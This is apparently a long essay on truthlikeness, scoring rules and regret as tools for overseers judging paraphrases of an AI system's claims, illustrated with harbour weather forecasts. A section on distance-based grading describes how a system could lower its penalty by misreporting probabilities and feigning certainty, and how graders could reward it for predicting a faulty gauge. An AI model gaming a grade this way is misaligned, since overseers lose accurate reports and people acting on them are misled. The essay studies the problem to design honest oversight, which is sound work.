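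Nowak's own reading of these statements was flawed because it used the standard logical rule that "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Since no real gas has a = 0, that rule also makes "if a = 0 and b = 0, then pV = 17" true. Niiniluoto instead takes the statements to describe what would happen if the ideal conditions held and everything else stayed as it is. On this reading, van der Waals' law implies both of the statements above it. If the law is true, so are they, but they are less informative and so further from the whole truth.

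A correction can also make things worse, as Niiniluoto notes, citing Theo Kuipers. For the compressed carbon dioxide, the ideal law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar and van der Waals' law gives 22.4. Correcting the ideal law only for the space the molecules take up gives 26.1, which is further off than before. The ideal law's two errors partly cancel, and this correction removes only one of them.

Some idealisations are hard to remove. Physicists who study boiling often treat the number of particles as infinite, because they could not solve the equations otherwise. *Deidealization* describes making models more realistic as both routine and difficult in economics, where policy makers and citizens expect realistic models.

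Niiniluoto replies that a theory as a whole can be close to the truth even if one of its assumptions is not. For example, Newton's stationary sun would need infinite mass, which no real body comes close to having. With a stationary sun, the square of a planet's period divided by the cube of its orbit's size is the same for every planet, as in Kepler's third law. Newton's full theory adds a correction for the planet's own mass, but this is only about 0.1 per cent even for Jupiter, the heaviest planet.

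Niiniluoto also points out that a correction can bring a theory closer to the truth even if nobody can then solve its equations. Adding air resistance that grows with the square of the speed makes a pendulum's equation much harder to solve, but the new equation may describe the pendulum better. The overseer should therefore score the forecast rather than each assumption behind it, unless people will use the assumptions for something else.

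### Getting the causes right

The half-corrected gas law predicts the pressure worse than the ideal law, but it includes a real cause that the ideal law ignores. Whether it is closer to the truth depends on whether closeness is judged by predictions or by causes. Northcott (2013) says in *Verisimilitude* that, roughly speaking, a scientific model is approximately true if it accurately captures the strengths of the causes present in a situation.

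Suppose a forecaster predicts a 30-knot wind because she thinks a storm is coming. The wind reaches 30 knots, but because the land has heated up and drawn in a sea breeze. The prediction is right, but a sailor who believes the explanation will expect the wind to blow all night, when it will drop after sunset. Getting the causes right matters whenever people use a forecast to work out something the forecaster did not tell them.

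Northcott accepts that such judgements apply only to particular models in particular situations, not to general theories. On this view, science progresses by mastering particular problems rather than by advancing in all areas at once. The pendulum is a good example, because the same formula can be excellent for a clock and useless for a playground swing.

Barnes answers Miller's argument about vocabulary with the idea of an approximate causal explanation, and argues that progress in explanation does not depend on language. But this helps only if people can agree on what the causes are and how strong each is. An overseer who doesn't understand an AI system's terms may find it easier to check the predicted wind speed than the system's reasons for predicting it.

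### Truth about part of the subject

Other philosophers identify which parts of a false statement are true instead of measuring its distance from the truth. On Stephen Yablo's account, a false statement can be wholly true about part of its subject. "A pendulum's period depends on neither the weight of the bob nor the width of the swing" is false, but if air resistance is ignored, it is exactly right about the weight. "Hot, rainy and still", said of a hot, rainy and windy day, is right about the heat and the rain. Describing a paraphrase this way is often more useful than scoring it, because it shows which part people can rely on.

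Newton da Costa and Steven French, in *Science and Partial Truth*, develop a different idea, called *quasi-truth*. A statement is quasi-true if some permissible way of filling the gaps in the available information would make it true. If the harbour's records show that a day was hot and rainy but don't cover the wind, "hot, rainy and still" is quasi-true, even if there was a gale. Quasi-truth is therefore a weak standard. An overseer can use it to check that a paraphrase fits what people have established so far, but not to measure how close the paraphrase is to the truth.

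Romero's theory of partial truth gives a statement a numerical score by dividing it into separate claims, scoring each one and taking an average, with more weight on claims that matter more to the question. Irrelevant remarks get a weight of zero, so padding a forecast with facts about the sea and the sun doesn't raise its score. However, many slightly relevant remarks can still hide a serious mistake in the average.

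The score also depends on how someone divides the statement into claims. In the example of the two components, the first description gives the second resistance as 240 ohms when the measured value is 200. This is equivalent to "at least 240 and at most 240". The claim "at most 240" is true, so counting it separately raises the score for the whole description from 0.85 to 0.9. This is another reason to fix the list of claims in advance.

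Even a fair average can hide a failure that matters. Suppose the second resistance must be right to within 20 ohms for the equipment to work. Both descriptions fail because they are off by 40 and 50 ohms, even though their average scores are about 0.85. Romero recommends reporting such failures separately. Another option is to use the lowest score among the relevant claims instead of the average. A forecast that scores 1 for rain and 0.4 for wind has a better average than one that scores 0.6 for both, but the second is better for a sailor who needs every part to be reasonably accurate.

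### Are good simplifications valuable because they are false?

All these accounts treat a departure from the truth as a flaw, even if sometimes a small one. Several philosophers think that this misunderstands idealisations. Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, calls the good ones "felicitous falsehoods", which draw attention to features they share with the facts and are true enough for the purpose at hand. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Elgin's later book, also called *True Enough*, gives the example of astronomers treating planets as points without size. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* adds that many real regularities show up only under idealising assumptions.

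Potochnik goes further and argues that idealisations help people understand the world because they are false. Game theory shows how cooperation can benefit everyone involved, whether governments or bacteria. If biologists replaced its false assumption about inheritance with the real genetics of one species, their account would be more accurate, but it would no longer show what that species has in common with others. Potochnik thinks this also explains why scientists keep using the ideal gas law when they have more accurate equations, and why they often have several models of the same thing.

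Michael Strevens argues that an idealisation signals that something makes no difference. A physicist who sets the forces between gas molecules to zero is telling other physicists that these forces do not matter to the behaviour she is explaining. Similarly, a forecaster who calls the wind "steady" may be telling a ferry captain to ignore the gusts.

*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the standard defence of idealisations, which is that they are harmless because they distort only irrelevant features. One objection is that many models do not divide neatly into accurate, relevant parts and inaccurate, irrelevant ones. The pendulum formula, for example, distorts the pull of gravity, which is the force that makes the pendulum swing.

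Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, defend the view that only the true or approximately true parts of an idealisation contribute to understanding. The false parts are merely convenient, because they make calculations easier and important features easier to notice. Their main example is again the ideal gas law. Physicists can derive a more accurate equation without assuming that molecules do not interact:

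PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. B corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for interactions between groups of three, and so on. At low density the volume is large, so all the corrections become tiny and the ideal gas law remains. The accurate calculation therefore takes more work but leads to the same conclusion as the idealisation, that the interactions do not matter. If the corrections had not become tiny, the idealisation would have been misleading.

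Sullivan and Khalifa also deny that a falsehood contributes to understanding just because it helps someone reach a truth. They imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to the behaviour of a gas only by holding the silly belief that gas particles are a community of sentient beings who have banished Einstein.

This reply works well for the gas law, where the accurate equation reduces to the simple one. It is harder to apply to cooperation, because it isn't clear that one accurate account would cover both governments and bacteria. *Understanding Realism* offers realists another option. It accepts that the best scientific models distort real systems throughout, but argues that the understanding people gain from them can still be factual.

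The two sides disagree less about what an overseer should do. Potochnik agrees that an idealised model should be approximately true as a whole, even if its individual assumptions are not. Niiniluoto also requires a theory that explains something to be close to the truth as a whole. So a useful false assumption does not excuse a misleading forecast. But an overseer who counts "steady" as a mistake in a forecast for a ferry captain is penalising a word that may have been accurate enough for the captain's purposes.

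The word is appropriate only if the gusts make no difference to the ferry. Physicists can check the ideal gas law against a more accurate equation, but people may have no such equation for a source claim they cannot state. They may still be able to run the forecasting system with and without gusts and see whether the ferry's predicted drift changes.

### What to record with a simplified claim

To judge how close a simplified claim is to the truth, a reader needs to know which cases it covers and how large its error may be in those cases. The claim about the pendulum needs both "for swings of up to 20 degrees" and "to within 1 per cent". Niiniluoto qualifies the gas law in a similar way, saying that if a and b are below certain small values, then pV is approximately equal to RT. Experimenters can test a statement like that, but almost any result could fit "pV is roughly RT".

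People also need to know which parts of the claim to take literally. Chakravartty borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who imagined a realistic painting with its perspective reversed and every colour replaced by its opposite. The altered painting gives just as much information as the original, but only to viewers who know how to read it. Similarly, a ferry captain who knows the convention will understand that a forecast of "a steady wind of 30 knots" ignores gusts, but a visitor in a dinghy may think there won't be any.

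A fuller version of the forecast would be: "From dawn until noon, outside the harbour wall, the average wind will be between 27 and 33 knots. This leaves out gusts and swell." The overseer can check the average against measurements, and the visitor knows to ask about gusts. If nobody can say what range a paraphrase covers, the overseer should rely on it only in conditions like those where someone has already checked it against the weather.

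## Estimating closeness when nobody can state the truth

Every score so far compares a paraphrase with the truth, so someone has to know the truth to use it. For this reason, critics such as Larry Laudan have doubted that a concept of truthlikeness is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a common version of their argument as a dilemma, in which the measure is useless because people who know the truth about a question don't need to measure how close other answers come to it, and people who don't know the truth can't.

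The first half of the dilemma fails for paraphrases, because a meteorologist who knows exactly what tomorrow's weather will be still has to decide which short sentence to give a sailor. The second half is more serious, because an overseer usually doesn't know the truth and may be unable to put it into words.

One reply is that people can learn part of the truth without learning all of it. Whether this brings them closer to the whole truth depends on what else they believe. If a reliable source tells the sailor that it will be hot, the sailor seems to be closer to the whole truth about the weather. But suppose someone thinks there are either 7 or 100 planets, and then learns, correctly, that there are more than 7. They now believe there are 100, which is much further from the true number, eight, than their original belief was.

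*Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* (Dunn, 2018) gives a similar case with probabilities, which fits the harbour well. Suppose the day will in fact be hot, rainy and windy. A forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to "cold, rainy and windy" and 0.19 to "hot, dry and still", and spreads the remainder over the other hot states, which she also considers possible. She then learns that it will be hot. This rules out the forecast she thought most likely, so her probability for "hot, dry and still" rises to about 0.95, and her probabilities of rain and of wind each fall from about 0.81 to 0.03. Before she learned this truth, she was wrong only about the temperature, and now she is wrong about both the rain and the wind.

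### Averaging over what might be true

Ilkka Niiniluoto's reply to the dilemma is that people can estimate a quantity they cannot observe. Nobody can see a bent coin's chance of landing heads, but anyone can toss it many times and make a good estimate. Closeness to the truth can be estimated too, by working out how close a statement would be in each state that might be actual and averaging the results, with more weight on the more probable states. This average is the statement's *expected truthlikeness*:

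expected truthlikeness of A = Σ (truthlikeness of A if state i is actual) × (probability of state i on the evidence)

The same formula gives an expected distance if distances replace truthlikeness, and lower is better. Suppose the overseer gives a probability of 0.6 to "hot, rainy and windy", 0.3 to "hot, rainy and still" and 0.1 to "cold, dry and still". The table compares two paraphrases, using the average distance of the states each one allows.

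| State that may be actual | Probability | Distance of "hot and rainy" | Distance of "hot, rainy and windy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hot, rainy, still | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cold, dry, still | 0.1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Expected distance | | 0.7 | 0.6 |

"Hot and rainy" has a 0.9 probability of being true, against 0.6 for "hot, rainy and windy", but the longer claim has the smaller expected distance from the truth. As before, a missing word adds more to the average distance than a 40 per cent chance of a wrong word.

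Penalising errors more heavily reverses the ranking. If a false claim counts double in Cevolani and Festa's simple count, "hot and rainy" gets an expected score of 0.47 and "hot, rainy and windy" only 0.4.

A paraphrase that is certain to be false can still have the smallest expected distance from the truth. Suppose the overseer knows that exactly one of the words "hot", "rainy" and "windy" is wrong, but has no idea which. The forecast "hot, rainy and windy" is then certainly false, and its expected distance is 1. Each of the three complete forecasts that might be true has a two-in-three chance of being wrong about two words, so its expected distance is 1.33.

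The same calculation can show which facts are worth checking. In the table's example, finding out for certain whether it will be windy, and then choosing the best paraphrase, would cut the expected distance from 0.6 to 0.2. Finding out about the rain would cut it only to 0.3. The Ramsey–Good theorem in decision theory implies that, for someone who chooses rationally, a check that takes no time or resources never makes the expected outcome worse, and improves it only if some result would change the choice.

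Expected truthlikeness is only an estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes actual progress, when a theory's truthlikeness rises, from apparent progress, when its expected truthlikeness rises. Dunn's forecaster made apparent progress because she became more confident of a complete forecast, but she moved away from the truth.

### When the truth is not on the list

Niiniluoto's formula needs a list of possible states that includes the actual one. Such a list is easy to make for the number of planets, which is certainly a whole number. But an AI system's source claim may match none of the states that people can list.

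This problem is mild when the harbour's words are only too coarse. A source claim about a particular pattern of gusts still falls under one of the harbour's eight states, so the expected distance at least measures closeness to the best description those words allow.

The formula has a worse problem if the source claim doesn't fall under any one state. Suppose the air will be still at the quay but violent a few hundred metres above it, and the difference will matter by the afternoon. People who can only call the day "windy" or "still" would split their probability between the two. Neither word is right, so the formula averages over the wrong possibilities, and more evidence for one word over the other will not fix that.

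The overseer can add an extra possibility, "none of these", but she cannot say how far each paraphrase is from a state that nobody has described. She can only set limits on that distance. Suppose she gives "none of these" a probability of 0.1, scales down the other probabilities, and assumes that no distance can exceed 3. The extra possibility then adds between 0 and 0.3 to each expected distance. Over the listed states, the expected distances of the two paraphrases in the table differ by only 0.09, so she can no longer tell which is closer.

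The overseer can therefore also use the estimate to spot rankings they should not rely on, which are those that a small probability of "none of these" could reverse. In the same example, "cold, dry and still" has an expected distance of 2.4. Based on the listed states, it is still 1.62 behind "hot, rainy and windy" after the scaling, so the extra possibility cannot reverse their order.

### Judging by predictions and evidence

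An overseer who cannot list the possibilities can still check whether a paraphrase leads to good predictions. Suppose she starts by treating every success rate for the word "windy", from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. She then learns that the wind blew on 18 of the 20 days when the harbour used that word. Her best estimate of the word's success rate is now 19/22, or about 86 per cent, if future days resemble those twenty.

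This record compares the paraphrase with the weather, not with the source claim. If the system is wrong and the paraphrase misrepresents it, the two errors can cancel, like the two errors in the ideal gas law. The overseer should therefore also compare the paraphrase with any predictions the system makes in ordinary terms. If an engineer paraphrases GraphCast's internal state as "still" on days when its output gives a wind of 25 knots, the paraphrase is faulty, whatever the actual wind is.

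Predictions can also succeed for a long time before they fail. A paraphrase that treats a cyclone's future position as the same as its present one will do well while cyclones move slowly, but twenty days of good predictions in those conditions are little evidence that it will do well when a cyclone moves fast.

In the 1990s, the philosopher Jesús Zamora Bonilla proposed an account he called "truthlikeness without truth". Roughly, it judges a theory by its similarity to the empirical findings that scientists have accepted, not to an unknown truth, and takes into account how informative those findings are. An overseer has what she needs to apply this account, since she can compare a paraphrase with the gauge, the flags and the waves without stating the whole truth.

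However, such a score measures how close a claim appears to be to the truth, given the evidence. People with different evidence will score the same paraphrase differently, and if all their evidence comes from a jammed wind gauge, "still" will score best. Using this score addresses the dilemma by changing what closeness means. That is reasonable for someone choosing between theories today, but the overseer also wants to know whether the evidence is misleading.

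### Asking the system for probabilities

The system may have far better evidence than the overseer. It could give its own probabilities for the harbour's eight states, and she could put them into Niiniluoto's formula. This helps only if the system reports its actual probabilities, so whoever trains it needs to grade them in a way that rewards honesty.

Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters expect the best grade if they state their real probabilities. If the rule is strictly proper, stating anything else gives a worse expected grade. A well-known example is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster whose real probability of wind is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.4 for saying 1. If the penalty were just the size of the difference, the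 expected penalties would be 0.48 and 0.4, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

But the Brier score over a list of states gives no credit for near misses. Someone certain that there are nine planets gets the same penalty as someone certain that there are nine billion. The philosopher James Joyce, who helped develop the use of such scores in the theory of knowledge, thought that this problem would disappear once the score covered all of a person's beliefs. Kepler's elliptical orbits were not exactly right, but anyone who believed in them would also believe many more truths than someone who believed in circular orbits.

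In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie shows that this doesn't work in general, for the same reason that counting consequences could not fix Popper's definition. Suppose a day is either hot or cold and either rainy or dry, which allows fifteen different claims about the weather. If the day is hot and rainy, a forecaster who is certain of "hot and dry" is wrong about eight of these claims, the same number as one who is certain of "cold and dry".

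Grading forecasts by distance can reward a system for misreporting its probabilities. Suppose the harbour numbers the wind 0 for still, 1 for a breeze and 2 for a gale, and a system's real probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Its penalty is the average distance between each level and the actual one, weighted by its stated probabilities. If it reports its real probabilities, the penalty is 1 on a still day, 0.8 in a breeze and 1 in a gale, for an expected penalty of 0.96. If it reports a breeze as certain, the penalties are 1, 0 and 1, and the expected penalty falls to 0.8.

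The system therefore gets a better grade by pretending to be certain of the outcome it considers least likely. The sailor hears "a breeze" and isn't told about the 40 per cent chance of a gale.

Squaring the errors and then weighting them by distance does not help. Douven proves in *Scoring in Context* that no such score is proper if its weights are larger for states further from the truth. In his example, a lecturer gives a student probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 of getting an A, a B or a C. Under one score of this kind, the lecturer can lower his expected penalty by changing these to 0.146, 0.548 and 0.306. If he then comes to believe the new figures, he can lower his expected penalty again by changing them further. After 442 rounds he settles on 0.083, 0.833 and 0.083. Two colleagues who start with quite different probabilities end up with the same figures, because the final figures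 depend only on the weights and not on what anyone knows about the student.

### Oddie's conflict between near misses and honesty

Oddie argues that the problem is more fundamental than a poor choice of formula. His main principle about near misses, *Proximity*, says that if a forecaster has spread probability over several states, moving all of it to the one nearest the truth should never make the grade worse.

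Ignoring wind, suppose the day is hot and rainy. Ann is certain it will be hot and dry. Ben gives "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy" a probability of one half each. Each of these states contains one mistake, so Proximity requires Ann's grade to be at least as good as Ben's.

We can grade Ann and Ben on the two claims "hot" and "rainy", with a penalty of 0 for certainty in the truth and 1 for certainty in a falsehood. Ann is right about the heat and completely wrong about the rain, so her total penalty is 1. Ben gives each claim a probability of one half. If the penalty for that is i per claim, his total is 2i.

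A proper score makes i less than one half. Someone whose real probability for a claim is one half expects a penalty of i for saying so. If they instead said they were certain the claim was false, they would expect a penalty of 1 or 0 with equal probability, an average of one half. A proper score must not give the honest answer a higher expected penalty than this, so i cannot exceed one half, and Oddie shows that it cannot equal one half either. Ben's total penalty is therefore less than 1, and he gets a better grade than Ann. Under the Brier score, i is a quarter, so Ben's penalty is 0.5 and Ann's is 1.

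The proof covers a wide range of scores. Besides propriety, it assumes that:

- The penalty for a claim grows as the stated probability moves away from the truth.
- Giving a true claim a probability of 0.7 costs the same as giving a false one 0.3.
- No penalty for a single claim is infinite.
- The total is a weighted sum of the penalties for separate claims.

Changing the weights doesn't remove the conflict. If the weights don't depend on the actual weather, Ann can match Ben only if there is no weight on single words such as "hot" or on claims that allow exactly one state or exactly three. Everyone is right about "hot or cold", so only "hot if and only if rainy" and its opposite can still affect the grades. Ann then does worse than someone who divides their probability between "hot and dry" and "cold and dry", although "cold and dry" has two mistakes. If the weights may vary with the actual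 weather, Oddie still derives a contradiction by adding a second principle, that replacing a state with a nearer one should improve the grade.

Allowing infinite penalties fails for a different reason. The logarithmic score, for example, gives an infinite penalty for certainty in a falsehood, so it usually penalizes certainty in a near miss as heavily as certainty in a wild error. Oddie leaves open whether a score that is not a sum of separate penalties could satisfy both demands, but thinks the prospects are poor.

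### Whether certainty in a near miss deserves credit

Several philosophers have answered that a proper score can reward near misses without satisfying Proximity. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, argues that Proximity is too strong. In one of her examples, there are three planets. One person is certain that there are four, and another gives equal probability to two and four. Both put all their probability one planet away from the truth, so Proximity does not allow the second person to score better. Schoenfield objects that someone can value nearness and also value spreading probability evenly over the false possibilities. Under Proximity, only nearness and the probability given to the truth matter.

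Dunn defends more directly the value of spreading probability across false states. A good set of probabilities should be high for truths and low for falsehoods. Suppose Ann puts all her probability on one false state, while Ben divides his among more than one. They do equally badly on the true state, because both give it zero, but Ben does better on the false states because he gives none of them more than one half.

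For oversight, this reply is convincing. A sailor who hears Ann's forecast leaves the waterproofs at home. Ben's forecast is no closer to the truth on average, but anyone who hears it knows that rain is as likely as not. A score that gave Ben no credit for this would encourage forecasters to sound more certain than they are.

Mărginean also gives up Proximity, and blocks the last step of Oddie's proof by scoring only mutually exclusive claims. But the weights in this proposal depend on which state is actual. If the system can predict the weights for each outcome, it can again improve its expected grade by misreporting.

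Douven thinks an improper score can still be useful for judging forecasters afterwards, if they didn't know about it when they made their forecasts. A television network might compare job candidates' old forecasts this way. Secrecy would not protect a training process, because training adjusts a system towards whatever scores well, even if nobody has told it the rule.

### A proper score that takes account of distance

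When the possible states have a natural order, the *ranked probability score* is both strictly proper and sensitive to distance. Epstein proposed it in 1969, and Murphy proved it strictly proper the same year. Douven points out that philosophers have mostly overlooked it.

The score uses the probabilities of claims of the form "at most this level" in place of the probabilities of single levels. If there are n levels, it is:

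score = [1/(n − 1)] × Σ (stated probability of "at most level k" − truth value of that claim)²

The truth value is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the sum runs over all the levels. With the three wind levels, only the claims "at most 0" and "at most 1" matter. If the day is still, a forecaster who was certain of a breeze is wrong about only the first claim and scores 0.5, while one who was certain of a gale is wrong about both and scores 1.

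The system with real probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 now does best by reporting them.

| Report | Expected penalty by average distance | Expected ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Feigned certainty in a breeze | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Both columns use the same errors on the "at most" claims. The average distance adds up the errors themselves, and the ranked probability score adds up their squares and divides by two. Squaring removes the reward for exaggeration, as it does in the Brier score.

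Oddie's result does not apply to the ranked probability score, because the score violates Proximity. It satisfies his other assumptions because it is a weighted sum of bounded, symmetrical penalties that grow with the error. Schoenfield notes that no weighted Brier score can satisfy Oddie's Proximity, and the ranked probability score is a weighted Brier score with all the weight on the "at most" claims. For example, if there is a breeze, certainty in a still day scores 0.5 and an even split between still and gale scores 0.25, although every level that either forecaster considered possible is one step from the truth.

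Schoenfield proves a more modest guarantee. Suppose two forecasts are identical except that the probabilities of two levels, both on the same side of the truth, are swapped. The forecast with the larger probability on the level nearer the truth always scores better.

The guarantee fails when the levels are on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose the wind has five levels and the truth is level 3. One forecaster gives 0.9 to level 1 and 0.1 to level 2. Another gives 0.9 to level 1 and 0.1 to level 5. The first forecast is nearer on average but gets the worse score, 0.45 against 0.41. This is because the second forecaster gave some probability to winds above level 2, which the first ruled out. It is debatable whether that deserves more credit than nearness, so an overseer who uses the score should know that it sometimes favors the forecast that is farther from the truth.

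The score also treats neighbouring levels as equally far apart, even if they stand for 5, 10 and 40 knots. It requires ordered states, and the harbour's eight states have no order, since "hot and dry" is neither more nor less than "cold and rainy". Schoenfield's method for such states is to grade "hot", "rainy" and "windy" separately with the Brier score. This is proper, but a forecaster can misreport how likely the conditions are to occur together without getting a worse grade. For example, giving probability 1/2 each to "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, dry and still" earns the same grade as giving all eight states equal probability, because "hot", "rainy" and "windy" each get 1/2 either way. But the chance of both rain and wind is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, which matters to a sailor who can cope with one but not both.

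McCutcheon proves in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy* that a strictly proper score can reward nearness to the truth for any finite list of states and any symmetrical measure of distance between them. One such score merges each pair of states in turn into a single state, applies the logarithmic score to the shortened list, and adds up the results, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. Probability placed near the truth earns more credit because it often counts as if it were on the truth itself.

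Suppose the day is still, and two forecasters both give stillness a probability of 0.5. The first gives 0.4 to a breeze and 0.1 to a gale, and the second reverses these. With weights of 1/(1 + distance), the first gets a penalty of 0.57 and the second 0.64. The guarantee is again weaker than Proximity, because it applies only if the better forecast gives the truth some probability and gives the nearer state no more probability than the worse forecast gives the further one. McCutcheon's score can also be infinite, and he leaves open whether a bounded score could do the same.

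### Keeping probabilities and distances apart

An overseer can often avoid the conflict by leaving distance out of the grade. She can use an ordinary proper score to get honest probabilities, then calculate the expected distances herself. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, "a breeze" has the smallest expected distance, 0.8, but she would also know that it has only a one in five chance of being right and that a gale is twice as likely. A system that had learned to minimise average distance would also have answered "a breeze", but without telling her how likely it was to be wrong.

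Scores that are sensitive to distance are still useful for comparing systems whose probabilities are imperfect. The real probabilities get the best expected result under every strictly proper score, but different scores of this kind can rank two flawed forecasts differently. If one system's errors are mostly near misses and another's are far off, the first will usually get a better ranked probability score, while the Brier score may not distinguish them.

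None of these scores works unless someone eventually finds out what happened. People who grade by a jammed gauge will reward a system for predicting what the gauge reads, just as they would reward a human simulator. A proper score can reward honest reports of "none of these" only if people can recognise afterwards that the list didn't cover the day. Sometimes they can recognise this without knowing what was missing. A sailor who nearly capsizes on a hot, dry, still day may not be able to say what the forecast missed, but can report that the list left something out.

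## Checking what people will infer and do

A small error in a paraphrase can become a large one as people combine the paraphrase with other things they know, draw conclusions and act on them. An overseer who has estimated only the paraphrase's distance from the truth has not assessed these later errors.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a boat leaks at 1.010 litres a minute and its pump removes 1.005. A mechanic reports the leak as 1.00 and the pump as 1.01, each within 1 per cent of the truth. The sailor concludes that the pump can keep up with the leak, when the boat is taking on about 7 litres a day. The sailor's reasoning is valid, but the two rates are so close that the error in the reported difference is three times the true difference.

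Learning something true can also turn a small error into a large one. There are 8 planets. If a person who believes there are either 7 or 100 learns that there are more than 7, they rule out the closer number and are left with 100.

True information is safest when it joins a plain list of true words, because each true word added lowers the average distance by half a mistake. Adding a true basic claim to other true beliefs can raise the average distance, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that under the average score it always brings a true belief closer to the truth. Suppose the harbour example has a fourth pair of words, cloudy or clear, and the day will be hot, rainy, windy and cloudy. A forecaster thinks it will be either that, or "cold, rainy, windy and cloudy", or "hot, dry, still and clear". The belief is true, and its average distance from the truth is 1.33. Learning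 that the day will be hot rules out the second possibility and raises the average to 1.5.

Small errors in the premises stay small in the conclusion if the conclusion varies smoothly with the premises. If a navigator calculates the distance covered in two hours by multiplying the boat's speed by two, an error of 1 knot in the speed puts the distance out by 2 nautical miles, and an error of 0.1 knots puts it out by 0.2. If an error never grows by more than a known factor between premise and conclusion, the navigator can calculate how accurate the premise must be to make the conclusion accurate enough. Over several steps the factors multiply, so five steps that each double the error make it 32 times as large.

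Even a smooth relationship can be steep. Suppose a boat that makes 5 knots has to travel 3 miles home against a current. If the current is 4 knots, as forecast, the trip should take 3 hours. If the current is really 4.4 knots, the forecast was only 9 per cent too low, but the trip takes 5 hours, and against a current of 5 knots the boat makes no progress.

A yes-or-no conclusion switches at a threshold, so a tiny error near the threshold can reverse it. "The pump can keep up" switches where the two rates are equal. If the pump removed 1.10 litres a minute, errors of 1 per cent wouldn't change the conclusion. The harbour's own words also have thresholds. If "windy" begins at 15 knots, a forecast of 14.9 knots instead of 15.1 changes the word and every plan that depends on it.

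The mechanic could have prevented the mistake by giving the possible error along with the figures. If each rate may be off by 1 per cent, the ranges for the leak and the pump overlap, and the sailor can see that nobody knows which is faster.

### From wrong words to wrong decisions

Many false conclusions do no harm because nobody acts on them. An overseer can measure the harm by *regret*, which is how much worse a person does by acting on the paraphrase instead of the source claim.

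Suppose a good day's sailing is worth 1 to the sailor, a day in harbour is worth 0.6, and a day out in the wind is worth 0. Heat and rain don't change these values. Tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy, so a sailor who acts on the source claim stays in harbour and gets 0.6.

| Forecast | Words wrong | What the sailor does | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 0 | Stays in harbour | 0 |
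| Hot, rainy and still | 1 | Goes out | 0.6 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | Stays in harbour | 0 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | Goes out | 0.6 |
| Hot and rainy | 0, with 1 missing | Depends on the sailor's guess about the wind | 0 or 0.6 |

When the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the forecast "hot, rainy and still" has only one wrong word, but a sailor who believes it will go out into the wind. A sailor who believes "cold, dry and windy" will stay in harbour, even though two of those words are wrong. Any score that gives the three words equal weight ranks these forecasts in the wrong order for this decision.

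To a sailor who hears "hot and rainy", going out looks better whenever they think the chance of wind is below 40 per cent. So a sailor used to calm summers will go out and lose just as much as one who heard "still".

Regret can be negative if the source claim is wrong. If the system mistakenly predicts wind and a careless engineer paraphrases its claim as "still", the sailor can go out and sail safely. The overseer should not give the paraphrase credit for this, because the same carelessness will be dangerous on a day when the system is right.

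### When closeness limits regret

A small distance guarantees a small regret only if the stakes change gradually with distance. Suppose any action's value changes by at most L per unit of distance between two states. Suppose also that the source claim correctly describes the actual state, and the paraphrase describes another state at distance d from it. Let *a* be the best action in the actual state and *b* the best action in the state the paraphrase describes.

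1. In the state that the paraphrase describes, *a* is worth at most L × d less than it really is.
2. Someone who believes the paraphrase chooses *b*, so *b* is worth at least as much as *a* in that state.
3. In the actual state, *b* is worth at most L × d less than that person expects.

Acting on the paraphrase can therefore cost at most two such changes:

regret ≤ 2 × L × distance

For the sailor, the value of going out differs by 1 between "windy" and "still". If distance is the number of wrong words, L is 1, and a single wrong word gives a limit of 2 on regret. This limit is useless because regret cannot exceed 1 on the sailor's scale.

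Measuring the wind in knots works better if the value of going out falls gradually, say by 0.03 per knot. Someone who acts on a forecast that is off by 2 knots then loses at most 0.12 of that value. But if the boat capsizes at 25 knots, the value drops suddenly at that speed. A sailor who relies on a forecast of 24 knots could then capsize in a wind of 26, even though the forecast was off by only 2 knots.

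The overseer can also define the distance between two states as the largest difference between them in the value of any action the sailor might take. L is then 1 by definition, and "cold, dry and windy" is at distance 0 from the truth, but this distance applies only to one person's decision.

Research on artificial agents relies on the same condition. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) discusses a standard test problem in which an agent must open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one of them. The reward is −1 for listening, 10 for opening the right door and −100 for opening the wrong one. If all differing observations count as equally far apart, the only general value for L is the whole range of rewards, which is 110 here. The resulting limit is valid but often too large to be informative. A distance that distinguishes small differences from large ones gives a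 useful limit when rewards follow what the agent observes.

Decisions that unfold over time need a further condition, because a small difference today may be a large one next week. According to *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023), the long-run value of a situation changes by at most this much per unit of distance:

L ÷ (1 − γ × growth)

Here γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, and "growth" is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two situations. If γ is 0.9 and differences grow by 5 per cent a step, the long-run value can change about 18 times as fast as the immediate reward. If differences grow by 12 per cent a step, γ × growth is greater than 1 and the formula gives no limit. This is a concern for weather, where small differences often grow quickly.

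### Translating by what a listener would believe

A paraphrase usually leaves people considering several possible states, some more likely than others, and the system's own message may have no human wording to compare it with. Andreas, Dragan and Klein offered a formal way to handle both difficulties in *Translating Neuralese* (2017). They trained pairs of artificial agents to play cooperative games, such as driving two cars to their goals without colliding when neither driver can see the other. The agents sent each other lists of numbers in a code they developed during training, which the researchers called "neuralese".

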